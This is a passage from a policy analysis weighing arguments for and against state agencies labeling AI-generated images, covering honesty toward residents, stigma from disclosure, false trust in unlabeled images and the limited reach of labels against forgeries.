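The best argument for labels is honesty. Residents pay for these images and may act on them, so a department should not let them think that an invented event happened. This holds even if labels change few minds. If a health department's labeled message persuades people as well as an unlabeled one, as the results of Gallegos and colleagues suggest for text, the department can disclose its use of AI without losing much influence. A critic could reply that it would be more honest not to publish realistic images of invented events at all. That is a good reason to use real photographs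 where they exist, but a department cannot safely photograph some scenes, such as a car crash.

A state could also set an example by labeling its images. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Fortune that when officials share AI content, they give other powerful people permission to share unlabeled synthetic material. Careful labeling might encourage others to label theirs. But no experiment described above tested whether institutions copy one another's labeling habits, and the White House's response to criticism suggests that those most willing to mislead would not follow the example. The example would also be weaker if the governor's own office did not label its images.

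Supporters can also argue that state purchasing creates demand for tools that mark their output. This matters less now that the AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks, but agencies could still influence products that the Act may not cover, such as generators sold only to organizations.

### Arguments against

The staff time that labeling takes is the least serious objection to it. An employee can type a caption in seconds, and the generator usually adds the hidden marks. Checking exported files, judging borderline edits and supervising contractors take longer. CDT could limit that work by requiring the full procedure only for lifelike images.

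Stigma is a more serious concern, because a label may make people doubt sound advice. An agency can reduce this risk by explaining why it used AI. In Li and Lu's study, people responded better when told that AI was used to protect privacy than when told it was used to save money or when given only a simple disclaimer. A health department might write, "AI image used to protect patients' privacy", but it should do so only if that is the real reason.

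A labeling policy could also lead people to wrongly trust unlabeled images. Consistent labeling reduces this risk within an agency's own feed, but not for posts by impostors. Agencies should therefore tell residents where to check whether a picture is official, and should avoid telling them that an unlabeled picture is real.

The most serious objection is that these labels would reach little misinformation, because state agencies publish a tiny share of the images people see and forgers will ignore CDT's guidance. The best reply is that official images have more influence than their number suggests. Residents may leave home because of an image from a fire department but might scroll past the same image from a stranger. A caption could be justified if it prevented even one mistaken evacuation. To deal with a forged evacuation notice, though, the department would need to have signed its genuine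 notices and to keep a public page showing what it has issued.
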